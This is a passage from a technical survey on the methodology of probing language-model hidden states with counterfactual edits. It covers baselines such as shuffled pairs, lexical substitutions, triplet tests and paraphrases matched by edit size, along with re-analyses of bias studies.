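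Park and colleagues also replaced the usual inner product with $u^\top \text{Cov}(\gamma)^{-1} v$, where $\text{Cov}(\gamma)$ is the covariance of the output vectors over the whole vocabulary. They did this because training doesn't fix the angles between these vectors. If we multiply every output vector by an invertible matrix $A$ and every final hidden state by $A^{-\top}$, the model's probabilities stay the same, but the cosines change. The inverse covariance rescales the space so that the vocabulary varies equally in every direction, which is a more thorough form of standardising. They call this a causal inner product because, under their assumptions, it places concepts that can vary independently at right angles.

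In LLaMA-2, most such concepts did come out nearly orthogonal, but critics have attacked this part of the paper. A LessWrong post, *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, argues that the orthogonality appears practically everywhere, even where it should not. Lee and colleagues add that the rescaling alone can make random vectors nearly orthogonal. This objection applies less to the projection test, because the random word pairs go through the same rescaling.

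But the test works only for words that are single tokens. LLaMA-2 splits "princess" in two, so even that word is excluded. Valois, Souza and colleagues (2024) found in *Frame Representation Hypothesis* that for most models, fewer than 1% of the entries in a large multilingual dictionary are single tokens. Lee and colleagues also point out that the theory covers only the last layer, so it doesn't justify claims about directions in the middle of a network.

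### Shuffled pairs

Random word pairs are also a weak baseline because they have no consistent difference. If country names occupy one region of the space and capital cities another, every difference from a country to a capital will point roughly from the first region to the second, even for a mismatched pair such as France and Beijing. Higher alignment than random pairs therefore shows that the model separates two classes of word, but not that it connects France with Paris.

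Shuffling the word pairs in a relation isolates the effect of the pairing. Fournier, Dupoux and Dunbar (2020), in *Analogies minus analogy test*, did this with older word vectors, which give each word one vector regardless of context. They kept the first words of a relation in place, permuted the second words so that no true pair remained, and computed the cosines between all the resulting difference vectors. They then computed the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen cosine between true difference vectors is higher than a randomly chosen shuffled one, and averaged it over 50 shuffles. An AUC of 0.5 means that the true pairs are no more parallel than the shuffled ones, and 1 means that every true cosine is higher than every shuffled one.

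Fournier and colleagues also explain why the usual analogy test is a poor guide. The test subtracts the vector for "France" from the vector for "Paris", adds the result to the vector for "China", and checks whether the nearest word is "Beijing". It can succeed only because "Beijing" was already close to "China". They conclude that separation between classes may partly explain why word analogies succeed, but that several popular sets of word vectors do encode the pairing itself.

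A researcher who applies this to sentences should be careful about which statistic to shuffle. For any permutation $\pi$ of the edited sentences,

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_i \left(h'_{\pi(i)} - h_i\right) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i h'_i - \frac{1}{n}\sum_i h_i$$

so the mean difference vector is the same for the true pairs and for every shuffle. Only the agreement among the individual difference vectors can change.

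Even agreement in direction can be trivial. If every edit in a study replaces "full" with "empty", then under mean pooling the difference vectors at the input layer are exactly parallel, because everything else in the sentence cancels. Shuffled pairs lack this cancellation, so the true pairs agree more in direction before the model has processed anything. Using different words for the property in different sentences ("full" and "empty", "packed" and "deserted") removes this guarantee.

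Later studies have developed both designs. *The quasi-semantic competence of LLMs* (2025) again uses the leave-one-out direction for the part–whole relation, and compares the projections of true part–whole pairs with those of random pairs. *An Algorithmic Account of Few-Shot Concept Induction in Language Models* (2026) uses a harder comparison. It computes vectors for how a list of examples shifts a model's representation, and finds that lists built on the same concept give more similar vectors than lists built on different concepts, even though the lists share no tokens. Shared words therefore can't explain the similarity, although words for the same concept may still have similar input vectors.

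### Distances between non-matching sentences

Random pairs can also be the main measurement. In representational similarity analysis, a researcher computes the distance between every two sentences in a set, does the same in a second model, and correlates the two lists of distances. A high correlation means that the models agree about which sentences are close together. Wu and Khosla (2026), in *Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models*, extend this to edited text. Model A reads only the original sentences $x_i$, while for model B they measure the distance from each original to the edited version $g(x_j)$ of every other sentence:

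$$\text{CF-RSA}(A, B; g) = \rho_S\left(d(f_A(x_i), f_A(x_j)),\; d(f_B(x_i), f_B(g(x_j)))\right), \quad i \neq j$$

Here $\rho_S$ is Spearman's rank correlation and $d$ is one minus the Pearson correlation between two vectors. The condition $i \neq j$ excludes the distance between a sentence and its own edit, so the correlation depends only on the position of each edited sentence relative to all the others. If the edit moves a sentence far enough to change its neighbours, the correlation falls. Using ranks removes part of the anisotropy problem, because the correlation is the same whether the distances run from 0 to 1 or from 0 to 0.01. A rogue dimension that varies between sentences can still distort the ranking.

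Wu and Khosla used 16 models, mean pooling and the second-to-last layer. Editing logical scope, such as changing "Nobody is riding the bicycle" to "A person is riding the bicycle", lowered the correlation from 0.43 to 0.18. Editing event roles ("The president advised the doctor" to "The doctor advised the president"), syntax or sentence order barely changed it. In a separate set of sentences, the correlation was 0.47 for intact text, 0.44 when one model received paraphrases, and 0.22 when it received the same words in scrambled order.

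The models may still respond to who advised whom, because a response can be real but so small next to the distance between unrelated sentences that the neighbours stay the same and the correlation doesn't change. The large drop for logical scope is also ambiguous, because that edit replaces "Nobody" with "A person", while the role swap keeps every word. Wu and Khosla answer that the drop is smallest in the first layer and grows through the middle of the network, which suggests that it isn't only lexical. This is reasonable evidence, but later layers could also amplify a difference that began with the words.

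### Why random pairs are a lenient baseline

A counterfactual pair shares most of its words and a random pair shares almost none, so even a model that ignores meaning will place the counterfactual pair closer together. Suppose a model gives each word a fixed vector, regardless of order and context, and for simplicity that these vectors have equal length and are at right angles to one another. "The glass was full when the guest arrived" and its edit share seven of their eight words, counting "The" and "the" as different words. Under mean pooling their cosine is 7/8, so their distance is 0.125. Two sentences with no words in common are at a distance of 1, so with no noise the normalised distance is also 0.125.

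Replacing "full" with "filled", or "glass" with "jar", also gives 0.125. In a sentence of 20 words, any one-word edit gives 0.05. In this model, the score depends only on the share of words that the edit replaces.

A researcher therefore has to compare the distance for a counterfactual pair with the distance for another one-word edit of the same sentence before attributing any part of it to the state of the glass. Rejecting the hypothesis that the counterfactual pair is as far apart as a random pair is not evidence of semantic sensitivity, however small the p-value. A normalised distance well above zero is not evidence either, because this model produces one without representing fullness.

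## Lexical substitutions: separating word form from meaning

Replacing "full" with "filled" changes the word but leaves the glass in roughly the same state. If this substitution moves the hidden states as far as the edit to "empty" does, the distance is no evidence that the model responded to the glass being empty. A lexical substitution is therefore a stricter baseline than a random pair.

The quantity of interest at layer $\ell$ is the difference between two distances from the same original sentence:

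$$\Delta_\ell = D_\ell(\text{original}, \text{counterfactual edit}) - D_\ell(\text{original}, \text{substitution})$$

A positive average over many sentences means the counterfactual edit moves the hidden states further than the substitution does. Whether this reflects meaning depends on how well the substitution matches the edit in every other respect.

### Building a substitution

1. **Change the same position.** An earlier edit can affect more tokens.
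2. **Keep the word class and grammatical form.** "The glass was fill when the guest arrived" is ungrammatical, and the model may respond to the error.
3. **Match the token count.** Otherwise one edit shifts the later words and the other does not.
4. **Match the frequency of the counterfactual word.** "Replete" is much rarer than "empty", so a large shift after "replete" may be a response to a rare word.
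5. **Check the meaning in context.** Readers who don't know the purpose of the study should judge whether the new sentence leaves the target property unchanged and whether it sounds natural. This has to happen before anyone sees the distances.
6. **Record how far apart the words' input vectors are.** The model has these vectors before any layer runs.

Tokenization can matter even when the content is the same. *TokDrift* (2025) rewrote code without changing what it does, and compared the hidden states of Qwen-32B before and after the rewrite. In the middle layers the hidden states were usually very similar, but for some spacing changes the similarity stayed low.

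Language models can help find candidate substitutes. *Conceptizer* (2026) has two models propose single words that could replace a marked word in a given sentence, with the same part of speech and form. It prompts them for a generous list because a third model then judges the candidates. Separating proposal from judgment is sensible, but the judge should not be the model under study. Otherwise the researcher would select substitutes using the same sense of similarity that the study is supposed to test.

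The sixth step matters because "full" and "filled" share a root and may start closer together than "full" and "empty". Suppose the Euclidean distance between the input vectors is 1.2 for "full" and "empty" and 0.8 for "full" and "filled", and that the distances between the sentences at layer 20 are 3.0 and 2.0. The counterfactual distance at layer 20 is 50% larger, but it was already 50% larger at the input. Dividing each distance by its starting value makes this visible:

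$$G_\ell = \frac{D_\ell(\text{full} \to \text{empty}) \,/\, \lVert e_{\text{empty}} - e_{\text{full}} \rVert}{D_\ell(\text{full} \to \text{filled}) \,/\, \lVert e_{\text{filled}} - e_{\text{full}} \rVert}$$

where $e$ is a word's input vector. Here $G_{20}$ is 1, so the layers have enlarged both differences equally. The ratio assumes that distances in later layers grow in proportion to the distance at the input, which may be false. A safer design uses several substitutes per sentence, some closer to "full" than "empty" is and some farther away, and checks whether the counterfactual edit stands out from substitutes at a similar starting distance.

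Synonyms may not start closer together than antonyms, because models learn word vectors from contexts, and antonyms such as "full" and "empty" appear in many of the same ones. *Do Language Models Encode Semantic Relations?* (2026) compared pairs of isolated words in three families of models. In Pythia, synonyms and antonyms differed modestly in cosine similarity at the input, and the difference disappeared in later layers. In GPT-2 and Llama 3.1, synonyms, antonyms and random words all converged to nearly the same similarity. *Relation Geometry in Semantic Space of Language Models* (2026) also found no geometric pattern for synonymy, although it found patterns for other relations between words. Researchers therefore have to measure the starting distances for the words in their own study.

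### How often supposed synonyms fail

Most automatic methods produce few usable synonyms. *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?* (Chiang and Lee, 2022) examines programs that try to fool a text classifier by swapping words for synonyms. One program takes its replacements from WordNet, a database that lists synonyms for each sense of an English word. For 26,600 words that it swapped in news articles, its replacement was a synonym for the sense used in the article only about 20% of the time. About 75% of the replacements were synonyms for a different sense, and about 4% were other forms of the same word. For example, WordNet's synonym for "recommend" as used in "I highly recommend it" is "commend". WordNet also lists "urge" and "advocate", but for a different sense, as when a travel agent recommends staying at home.

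The failure rate may be lower in a probing study, because the program kept swapping words until the classifier made a mistake, which probably favours replacements that change the meaning. Some of the sense labels may also be wrong, since an automatic tool assigned them. But a study that draws synonyms from WordNet without checking the sense can also pick replacements that change the meaning.

Other sources of candidates did worse. Chiang and Lee took each word's 30 nearest neighbours in a set of word vectors adjusted to pull synonyms together and push antonyms apart. On average, 0.22 of the 30 were synonyms in the right sense. When BERT filled in a blank in place of the word, the average was 0.08, and its suggestions occasionally included antonyms. These counts somewhat understate the number of good replacements, because any that WordNet doesn't list count as failures.

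Automatic filters don't solve the problem. Chiang and Lee tested whether cosine similarity between word vectors could separate right-sense synonyms from other replacements. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is random guessing, it scored 0.627 against wrong-sense synonyms. It scored only 0.433 against other forms of the same word, so a stricter threshold would favour "recommends" over "commend". Filtering whole sentences was no better. A widely used sentence encoder, which turns a sentence into one vector, scored sentences with antonyms about as similar to the original as sentences with synonyms. A grammar checker also missed most wrong verb forms, reporting 0.97 errors per text when Chiang and Lee had made an average of 4.37 verbs ungrammatical.

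Invalid synonyms usually hide a real effect. As an invented example, suppose that valid substitutions move the hidden state by 0.040, the counterfactual edit moves it by 0.055, and wrong-sense synonyms move it by 0.060 because they change the meaning in some other way. If three quarters of the substitutions are invalid, the baseline is

$$0.25 \times 0.040 + 0.75 \times 0.060 = 0.055$$

and the effect vanishes. Other forms of the same word can cause the opposite error. If "fills" for "filled" moves the hidden state by only 0.020, then a baseline built from such swaps makes almost any counterfactual edit look large. Selecting substitutes by cosine similarity has the same effect, because it keeps the words that a model already places close to the original. Human judgement is slower but avoids this, and a study should report how many candidates the readers rejected.

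### Synonyms against random words

Before comparing "empty" with "filled", a researcher can check whether the distance measure separates synonyms from random words. A measure that fails this easier test is unlikely to detect a change in a single property.

Qureshi, Rice and Wolpert (2026), in *Distance-to-Distance Ratio*, ran such a test on 500 excerpts from *Dracula* and *The Hacker Crackdown*. They replaced one, two or three words in each excerpt, once with synonyms and once with random words, keeping the token count equal. They then compared each version with the original by the cosine of mean-pooled vectors, by the cosine of the last token, and by a measure of their own:

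$$\text{DDR} = \frac{\max_i d(x_i, x'_i)}{\max_i d(y_i, y'_i)}$$

Here $x_i$ and $y_i$ are the input and output vectors of token $i$ in the original text, $x'_i$ and $y'_i$ are those in the changed text, and $d$ is the Euclidean distance after scaling each vector to length 1. When only one word is replaced, the numerator is the distance between the two words' input vectors. Qureshi and colleagues expected a higher ratio for synonyms because they thought the model shrinks differences between coherent texts and enlarges them when a random word makes a text incoherent.

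Mean pooling barely distinguished the two kinds of replacement. With one word changed, an excerpt's scores for the synonym and the random word had a correlation of 0.94, so the scores depended mainly on the excerpt. We would expect this from averaging, since the excerpts had about 46 words on average and a single word contributes about 2% of the mean. The last token distinguished them better with one replacement (a correlation of 0.50), but its correlation rose to 0.92 with two. For the new ratio, the correlations were 0.47, 0.65 and 0.67 for one, two and three replacements.

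Qureshi and colleagues conclude that their ratio separates synonyms from random words better than the cosine does. Their other statistic, the earth mover's distance, measures how far one distribution of scores would have to shift to match another. With one replacement, it was about 0.6 for the ratio and 0.00006 for mean pooling, but the researchers say that these values are not comparable across methods. Cosines near 1 hardly vary, whereas the ratio has no upper limit. A fairer comparison would be the share of excerpts in which the synonym scores higher than the random word. The researchers also don't report the input and output distances separately, so part of the separation may come from the input vectors alone.

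Their example shows how hard it is to build the materials. The original sentence is "Police treasure good relations with the business community." The synonym version replaces "good" with "right", a synonym for a different sense of the word. The random version replaces it with "than", which breaks the grammar. A measure could separate these two versions by detecting the grammatical error, without any information about what "good" means. A random adjective of similar frequency, such as "cold", would make a better comparison.

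### Crossing word form with meaning

A substitution changes the word and keeps the meaning. Words with several senses allow the reverse, because "bank" can mean a lender in one sentence and a riverside in another. Ait Hou and Hwa (2026), in *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?*, combined the two changes in a 2 × 2 design:

| | Same sense | Different sense |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Same word** | "bank" as a lender in two sentences | "bank" as a lender and as a riverside |
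| **Different word** | a word and its synonym | two unrelated words |

They used 407 nouns and verbs from SemCor, a collection of texts in which people have labeled the sense of each word. Using these labels avoids most of the wrong-sense synonyms that Chiang and Lee found. In nine models with 110 million to 70 billion parameters, they recorded the activations at the target word inside each layer's feed-forward block, which processes each token separately. These activations help to determine the hidden states but are distinct from them. They then computed the average similarity $M$ for each of the four kinds of pair.

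Two uses of the same word with different senses were consistently more similar than two different words with the same sense. To measure by how much, Ait Hou and Hwa define the lexical contribution ratio:

$$R_{\text{lex}} = \frac{M_{\text{same word, different sense}} - M_{\text{different word, same sense}}}{M_{\text{same word, same sense}} - M_{\text{different word, different sense}}}$$

The ratio is easier to interpret if the two effects simply add up. Let $w$ be the similarity that a shared word adds, and $s$ the similarity that a shared sense adds. The top of the fraction is then $w - s$ and the bottom is $w + s$, which gives

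$$\frac{w}{s} = \frac{1 + R_{\text{lex}}}{1 - R_{\text{lex}}}$$

A ratio of 0 means that word and sense contribute equally, and a ratio of 1 means that only the word matters. In GPT-2, the ratio fell from 0.74 in the first layer to 0.29 in the last. By this formula, sharing a word added about 6.5 times as much similarity as sharing a sense in the first layer, and 1.8 times as much in the last.

Ait Hou and Hwa support the assumption of additivity by reporting that the interaction between the two effects was below 0.04 in all models. That is small if the similarities cover a wide range, but in the largest model, LLaMA-2-70B, the numbers imply a range of only about 0.09, so an interaction close to 0.04 would matter.

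The ratio doesn't always fall steadily through the layers. GPT-2's rises slightly in layers 8 and 9, and the ratio for ELECTRA, another early model, drops to 0.25 in the middle layers before climbing to 0.54 in the last. Researchers therefore can't assume that the last layer is the one least affected by word form.

#### Is the effect inherited from the input?

Two uses of "bank" start with the same input vector whatever the sense, so some effect of word form is inevitable. Ait Hou and Hwa claim that the effect is more than an inheritance from these vectors. They computed the same ratio from the input vectors alone and set a criterion: a higher ratio inside the layers would show that the effect is not simply inherited. These are the results for six of the models:

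| Model | Input vectors | First layer | Lowest layer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-2 | 0.713 | 0.735 | 0.290 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 0.720 | 0.751 | 0.270 |
| BERT | 0.778 | 0.662 | 0.209 |
| ELECTRA | 0.727 | 0.686 | 0.250 |
| Pythia-12B | 0.891 | 0.913 | 0.288 |
| LLaMA-2-13B | 0.815 | 0.911 | 0.250 |

The claim mostly fails this test. BERT and ELECTRA don't meet the criterion even in the first layer. The other four models and two smaller Pythia models do, but all except LLaMA-2-13B exceed their input values by at most about 0.03. GPT-2 is below its input value from the second layer onwards, and the two large models are far below theirs at every later layer with a published figure. The data better fit a simpler reading, in which word form dominates at the input and the layers gradually reduce its share without removing it. This is still a serious problem for a probing study, since word form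 contributed more than meaning at every layer of every model.

If a shared word always gives a cosine of 1 at the input, the input ratio reduces to the average cosine distance between synonyms divided by the average distance between unrelated words. Inflected forms such as "banks" make this only approximate. Synonyms therefore start about 71% as far apart as unrelated words in GPT-2, and about 89% as far apart in Pythia-12B. At the input, a typical synonym is only slightly closer to the original word than a random word is, although a word with the same root, such as "filled", may be closer.

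Only 251 of the 407 words had a suitable synonym, although those words resembled the others on the comparisons that don't require a synonym. The SemCor texts date from the 1960s, so Ait Hou and Hwa repeated the analysis on 20 nouns in Wikipedia sentences. The word-form effect appeared again at every layer of the three models they tried. In GPT-2 the ratio fell from 0.98 to 0.57 and was higher than with SemCor, so the exact values depend on the words and texts.

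Counterfactual probing normally covers three of the four combinations of keeping or changing the word and the property. The identical pair keeps both, the lexical substitution changes only the word, and the counterfactual pair changes both. The fourth combination would keep the word "full" but make the glass not full, which requires changing another part of the sentence, such as by adding "not". Without it, a researcher can't check whether the effects of word and property are additive, and $\Delta_\ell$ measures the property's effect only for cases where the word also changes.

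Ait Hou and Hwa also tried to remove word form from the activations. For each of 62 words, they subtracted its synonym's average activation from the word's own, then found the main directions among these differences. Removing 20 of these directions from GPT-2's 3,072 dimensions reduced the advantage of a shared word over a shared sense from 0.119 to 0.047, and removing 50 reversed it. This correction warrants caution because the paper also reports that same-word similarity rose and synonym similarity fell. Those changes would have widened the gap, so at least one of these results must contain an error.

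### The triplet test

Another approach makes meaning and wording compete directly. Rizwan, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models*, used sets of three sentences: an anchor $a$, a paraphrase $p$ with the same meaning, and a distractor $d$ that shares many of the anchor's words but means something else. For example:

- Anchor: "People standing near a table with open pizza boxes"
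- Paraphrase: "Individuals are positioned close to a table with open pizza boxes."
- Distractor: "People standing near a table with closed pizza boxes."

A model succeeds on a triplet if the anchor and the paraphrase are closer to each other than either is to the distractor. Over a set $\mathcal{D}$ of triplets, the success rate at layer $\ell$ is

$$SR_\ell = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{D}|} \sum_{(a,p,d) \in \mathcal{D}} \mathbb{1}\left[ D_\ell(a,p) < \min\{D_\ell(a,d),\, D_\ell(p,d)\} \right]$$

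where $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 if it doesn't. Three unrelated random vectors would succeed a third of the time, since any of the three distances could be the smallest.

Rizwan and colleagues tested versions of Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3 and two embedding models trained to place texts with similar meanings close together. They drew triplets from two datasets. The pizza example comes from SugarCrepe++, a set of 4,752 image captions in which the distractor changes or swaps an object, an attribute or a relation. The other dataset, CounterFact, contains statements about named people and places. One of its anchors is "Justin Fleming was originally from", with the paraphrase "Justin Fleming was native to" and the distractor "Andrew Durante is originally from".

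The embedding models were almost perfect on CounterFact but did much worse on SugarCrepe++. They did best when the distractor changed the main object of the caption, and poorly when only an attribute or a relation changed. Rizwan and colleagues attribute these differences to the size and kind of the change, since a different name is more obvious than a different adjective.

Word overlap may also explain part of the gap. The model from the discussion of random pairs gives each word a fixed vector at right angles to all others and ignores word order. On the pizza triplet, the anchor shares eight of its nine words with the distractor but only six with the longer paraphrase. The model fails because the anchor's cosine is 0.89 with the distractor and 0.60 with the paraphrase. On the Justin Fleming triplet, the anchor shares three of its five words with the paraphrase and two with the distractor,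 while the paraphrase and the distractor share none. The model succeeds without representing meaning, because the person's name counts as shared wording. We can't tell from one example how common this is in CounterFact, but a study that uses the triplet test should report how well such a word-counting model does.

Some SugarCrepe++ distractors only rearrange the anchor's words. In one, a child who "holds a spoon and looks at a cupcake" becomes a child who "looks at a spoon and holds a cupcake". The word-counting model gives these two sentences a distance of zero, so it must fail on such items, and any model that succeeds must use information about word order.

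Success rates also varied with depth. With mean pooling, they often dipped in the middle layers, then recovered and levelled off in the upper ones. With the last token, they stayed flat or rose slowly over the same range. Instruction-tuned models, which get extra training to follow requests, had rates similar to their untuned versions until about halfway through the network, then improved faster. But failures on SugarCrepe++ were still common in the upper layers.

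In a separate test, Rizwan and colleagues trained a linear classifier to identify each input token from its hidden state, and it did worst in roughly the same middle layers where the dip occurs. The dip therefore doesn't mean that these layers hold the most information about individual words. Together with the triplet result, the classifier's result suggests that these layers have obscured the words' identities without yet organising sentences by meaning.

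Acevedo and colleagues found a different profile in DeepSeek-V3, where the similarity of paraphrases was low in the early layers, high in the central ones, and clearly lower again only at the last layer. The two findings are compatible because Acevedo and colleagues measured how well paraphrases match without including a distractor. A layer can bring paraphrases closer together while placing near-copies with a different meaning closer still, so high similarity between paraphrases is not enough to show that a layer's representations depend more on meaning than on wording.

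### When distance misses the property

The triplet test is demanding, because a one-word change of meaning has to outweigh the rewording of a whole sentence. A model can fail it and still represent the property. Lin (2026), in *Perceptual Reality Transformer*, gives a small constructed example. Let $u$ and $u'$ be vectors of length 1 for two wordings of the same content, with cosine $\rho$, and let one extra coordinate hold the property, as $+\epsilon$ or $-\epsilon$. The original is $q = (u, \epsilon)$, its paraphrase is $p = (u', \epsilon)$, and the sentence with the opposite property is $n = (u, -\epsilon)$. Then

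$$\cos(q,p) - \cos(q,n) = \frac{\rho - 1 + 2\epsilon^2}{1 + \epsilon^2}$$

which is negative whenever $2\epsilon^2 < 1 - \rho$. With $\rho = 0.9$ and $\epsilon = 0.2$, the cosine is 0.904 for the paraphrase and 0.923 for the sentence with the opposite meaning, so cosine similarity picks the wrong one. But the last coordinate is 0.2 for the original and the paraphrase and −0.2 for the other sentence. A linear readout, which computes a weighted sum of the coordinates, recovers the property every time.

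Real sentence encoders behaved similarly. Lin built 672 test cases covering seven properties, including duration, motion, location and negation, from templates about seeing things, such as "I saw x continuously" against "I saw x for just an instant". In each case, an encoder had to place the original sentence closer to a paraphrase than to a sentence with the opposite meaning. When the opposite sentence kept as much of the original wording as possible, MiniLM, a small encoder, got every duration, motion and location case wrong but every negation case right.

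Lin then trained a separate linear probe for each property. Average accuracy was 83.9% for MiniLM, 93.5% for MPNet (another sentence encoder) and 64.0% for the text part of CLIP, compared with about 50% for guessing. The probes were trained and used different inputs from the cosine test, so their scores are not directly comparable with the cosine results. The sentences were also AI-written, and each probe was tested on only 48 decisions. CLIP's probe for motion was right only 37.5% of the time. Still, the results show that a property can be present in the vector even when the cosine test fails. *Do Language Models Encode Semantic Relations?* reports the same contrast for synonyms and antonyms, which trained probes could tell apart in models where the cosine could not.

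The same weakness affects the comparison with a lexical substitution. Suppose a change of word moves the hidden state by 1.0, and the change from full to empty adds a movement of 0.3 at a right angle. The counterfactual edit then moves the hidden state by $\sqrt{1.0^2 + 0.3^2}$, or about 1.04, in total. If "filled" moves it by 1.0, the two edits differ by only 4%, and variation between words could easily hide that difference in a small set of sentences. If "filled" moves it by 1.1, $\Delta_\ell$ is negative even though the model clearly represents fullness. A null result on distance is therefore weak evidence that the model does not represent the property.

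The direction of an edit can show a change in meaning that its distance misses. A researcher can estimate a direction for fullness from other counterfactual pairs, such as "packed" and "deserted", and project both difference vectors onto it. In the example above, if the estimate is accurate, the edit to "empty" moves 0.3 along this direction and the edit to "filled" moves 0, however far each moves in total. A trained probe can also detect this difference, but if every training sentence contains either "full" or "empty", it may learn to distinguish the words rather than the states. Lin reduced this risk by training the probes on one wording and testing them on another.

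## Matching the size and kind of the edit with paraphrase baselines

Many counterfactual edits replace several words, such as every gendered word in a patient's history, so a lexical substitution is too small a control for them. A paraphrase baseline rewords the original without changing its meaning, and the researcher can choose how much text it changes. It works as a control only if it changes about as much text as the counterfactual edit.

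### Why a free rewording is the wrong reference

"The glass was full when the guest arrived" could be reworded as "Nobody could have poured another drop by then", which means roughly the same but shares no words with it. In the word-counting model from the discussion of random pairs, changing "full" to "empty" gives a distance of 0.125, while this rewording gives a distance of 1. A researcher who compared the two would conclude that emptying the glass matters far less than rewording the sentence, even though the distances reflect only how many words changed. It is just as easy to overestimate an edit's effect by comparing an edit that rewrites half a text with a one-word paraphrase.

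Model outputs also depend on edit size, the share of tokens that an edit changes. Yang and colleagues had GPT-5.2 paraphrase the 100 MedPerturb cases at five edit sizes, from 5% to 60% of tokens, and gave the paraphrases to Llama 3.1 8B. The flip rate rose from 6% to 14% on whether the patient could manage at home, and from 5% to 13% on whether the patient needed a visit. It stayed flat on the third question, about tests and referrals, because the model answered "yes" for almost every case. Each rise is only about eight answers in a hundred, so the exact shape of the curve is uncertain.

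The curve also suggests that dividing flips by edit size is a poor correction. On the first question, changing twelve times as much text only slightly more than doubled the flips, so flips per percentage point of edit size fell from 1.2 to 0.23. Dividing would therefore make a small paraphrase look about five times as potent as a large one. Comparing edits of the same size is safer.

### The matching procedure

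Yang and colleagues measure edit size as the smallest number of tokens one would have to insert, delete or replace to get from one text to the other, divided by the number of tokens in the original. They build a separate paraphrase for each prompt and each counterfactual edit:

1. Compute the size of the counterfactual edit.
2. Ask a language model for a paraphrase that changes the same share of tokens.
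3. Measure the paraphrase, tell the model what share it changed, and ask again until the share is within 0.5 percentage points of the target, for up to 50 attempts.
4. If no attempt succeeds, keep the closest one that doesn't exceed the target.

In the few cases where every attempt was too large, they asked for synonym replacements only.

The last step is deliberately one-sided. An oversized paraphrase would make the counterfactual edit's effect look small by comparison, so a null result might only reflect the baseline's size. An undersized paraphrase can cause the opposite error, where the counterfactual edit has the larger effect because it changed more text.

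Small targets are easy to match. In one 58-token message about arm pain after sneezing, the gender swap changed a single token (1.7%), and the matched paraphrase replaced "somewhat intense ache" with "fairly intense ache". Of the 204 MedPerturb paraphrases with targets up to 20%, all but four were within the tolerance. Of the 196 with targets above 20%, only 43 were within it, and the rest fell short by 27.4 points on average. Nearly all the large targets came from the uncertain and colourful rewrites, which can add several times the original's length. A few extreme cases account for much of the average shortfall, and half of the paraphrases for colourful rewrites reached at least 97% of their target.

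For a one-word edit of a short sentence, the procedure reduces to lexical substitution. In an eight-token sentence, one token is 12.5%, so a paraphrase has to change exactly one token to match the edit within half a percentage point. The procedure then has all the problems of finding true synonyms. It also doesn't specify which word changes, so a study of hidden states has to match position separately.

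### Four re-analyses

Yang and colleagues used matched paraphrases to re-examine claims about demographic and stylistic sensitivity.

| Dataset | Texts and models | Counterfactual edits | Result with matched paraphrases |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MedQA | 919 exam questions on diagnosis; two DeepSeek-R1 models (8B and 70B) | Swap all gendered words | 8B: 14.9% of answers flipped, against 14.1% for paraphrases (p = 0.272). 70B: 7.4% against 6.0% (p = 0.038) |
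| MedPerturb | 100 patient cases, three triage questions; Llama 3.1 (8B and 70B) | Swap or remove gender; rewrite in uncertain or colourful language | 5 of 120 tests significant |
| Q-Pain | 50 patient descriptions; GPT-2 Large | Change race and gender (28 pairs of groups) | 5 pairs differed significantly; for 4 of them the paraphrase also had a significant effect |
| DiscrimEval | 70 yes-or-no decisions about people; Llama 3.1 (8B and 70B) | Change the age, race or gender of a 60-year-old white man (14 contrasts) | 0 of 14 contrasts significant |

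The MedQA experiment excluded questions where gender was clinically relevant, so an ideal model would have flipped no answers. Gender swaps flipped 14.9% of the smaller model's answers, but rewording a random sentence flipped 14.1%, a difference of about seven questions, so the 14.9% is not good evidence of serious gender bias. In the larger model, gender swaps flipped about 13 more answers than paraphrases did, and the Jensen–Shannon divergence was also larger (p = 0.016). Neither difference would be significant after correcting for the four tests in this experiment, so this is weak evidence of a small gender effect.

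The 120 MedPerturb tests apply five metrics to the same 24 combinations of edit, question and model. The five significant results all come from the two colourful-language combinations already mentioned, so they are not five separate findings. The choice of baseline made a large difference. Colourful language flipped the smaller model's answers to the home-care question 26 percentage points more often than a short irrelevant prefix did, but only 17 points more often than a matched paraphrase did. For the larger model, the gap fell from 10 points to 2. The gender edits exceeded neither baseline.

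The Q-Pain result doesn't rule out an effect of race beyond that of rewording. GPT-2 Large's answers often shift after rewording (18 of the 28 paraphrase tests were significant after correction). But two significant effects can differ greatly in size, so finding both a race effect and a paraphrase effect doesn't show that they are equal. Yang and colleagues ran direct comparisons only of Black and Asian men with white men, and neither pair was among the five that had differed significantly.

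In DiscrimEval, some raw effects were large. Changing the person from white to Black raised the larger model's log-odds of a "yes" by 1.00 on average, which would move a probability of 50% to 73%. No contrast passed the corrected threshold against the paraphrases (0 of 14), but the tests compared only how far the answers moved, not in which direction. Suppose the race change always raises the log-odds by 1, while paraphrases raise them by 1 in half the scenarios and lower them by 1 in the rest. Both kinds of edit could then produce similar average divergences, even though only the race change systematically favours a group. The result is therefore good evidence that the demographic edits didn't move answers unusually far, but weaker evidence that the model treats the groups alike. In the biography task, where Yang and colleagues did test direction, gender swaps had a clear effect beyond that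 of the paraphrases.

### What carries over to hidden states

All four re-analyses measure outputs. Comparisons of hidden states also need a baseline of the same size as the edit, but the numbers from these re-analyses don't carry over to them. Flip rates rose slowly with edit size, whereas distance in the word-counting model is directly proportional to edit size. In that model, going from 5% to 60% of tokens would increase the distance twelvefold. Real layers will differ from this model, probably least at the input. A researcher can measure how distance depends on edit size by building paraphrases that change different fractions of the tokens and plotting their distance from the original, separately for each layer and pooling method.

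An edit's effect on the output is also a poor guide to its effect inside the model. In *Hidden-State Privacy Has an Empty Middle*, Bell (2026) ran 12 pairs of short texts through GPT-2 Small and counted how many internal features switched on or off. These features come from a separate network trained to decompose the model's activations. Changing "In the year 2025" to 2026 switched 3,743 features, more than any other edit, but the KL divergence between the two texts' next-token probabilities was only 0.033. A surface change to "import numpy as np" switched only 669 features but gave a divergence of 0.496.

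#### Rewrites that move the geometry more than meaning does

One test on hidden states included a rewording control, and the control undermined the semantic interpretation. Eliasof (2026), in *How Language Models Compress and Compare*, studied multiple-choice prompts by measuring how the hidden states of different tokens vary together. With $\tilde{H}$ for the matrix of a prompt's hidden states at one layer, one row per token, after subtracting their average, and $D$ for the number of dimensions, the token covariance map is

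$$C = \frac{1}{D}\,\tilde{H}\tilde{H}^\top$$

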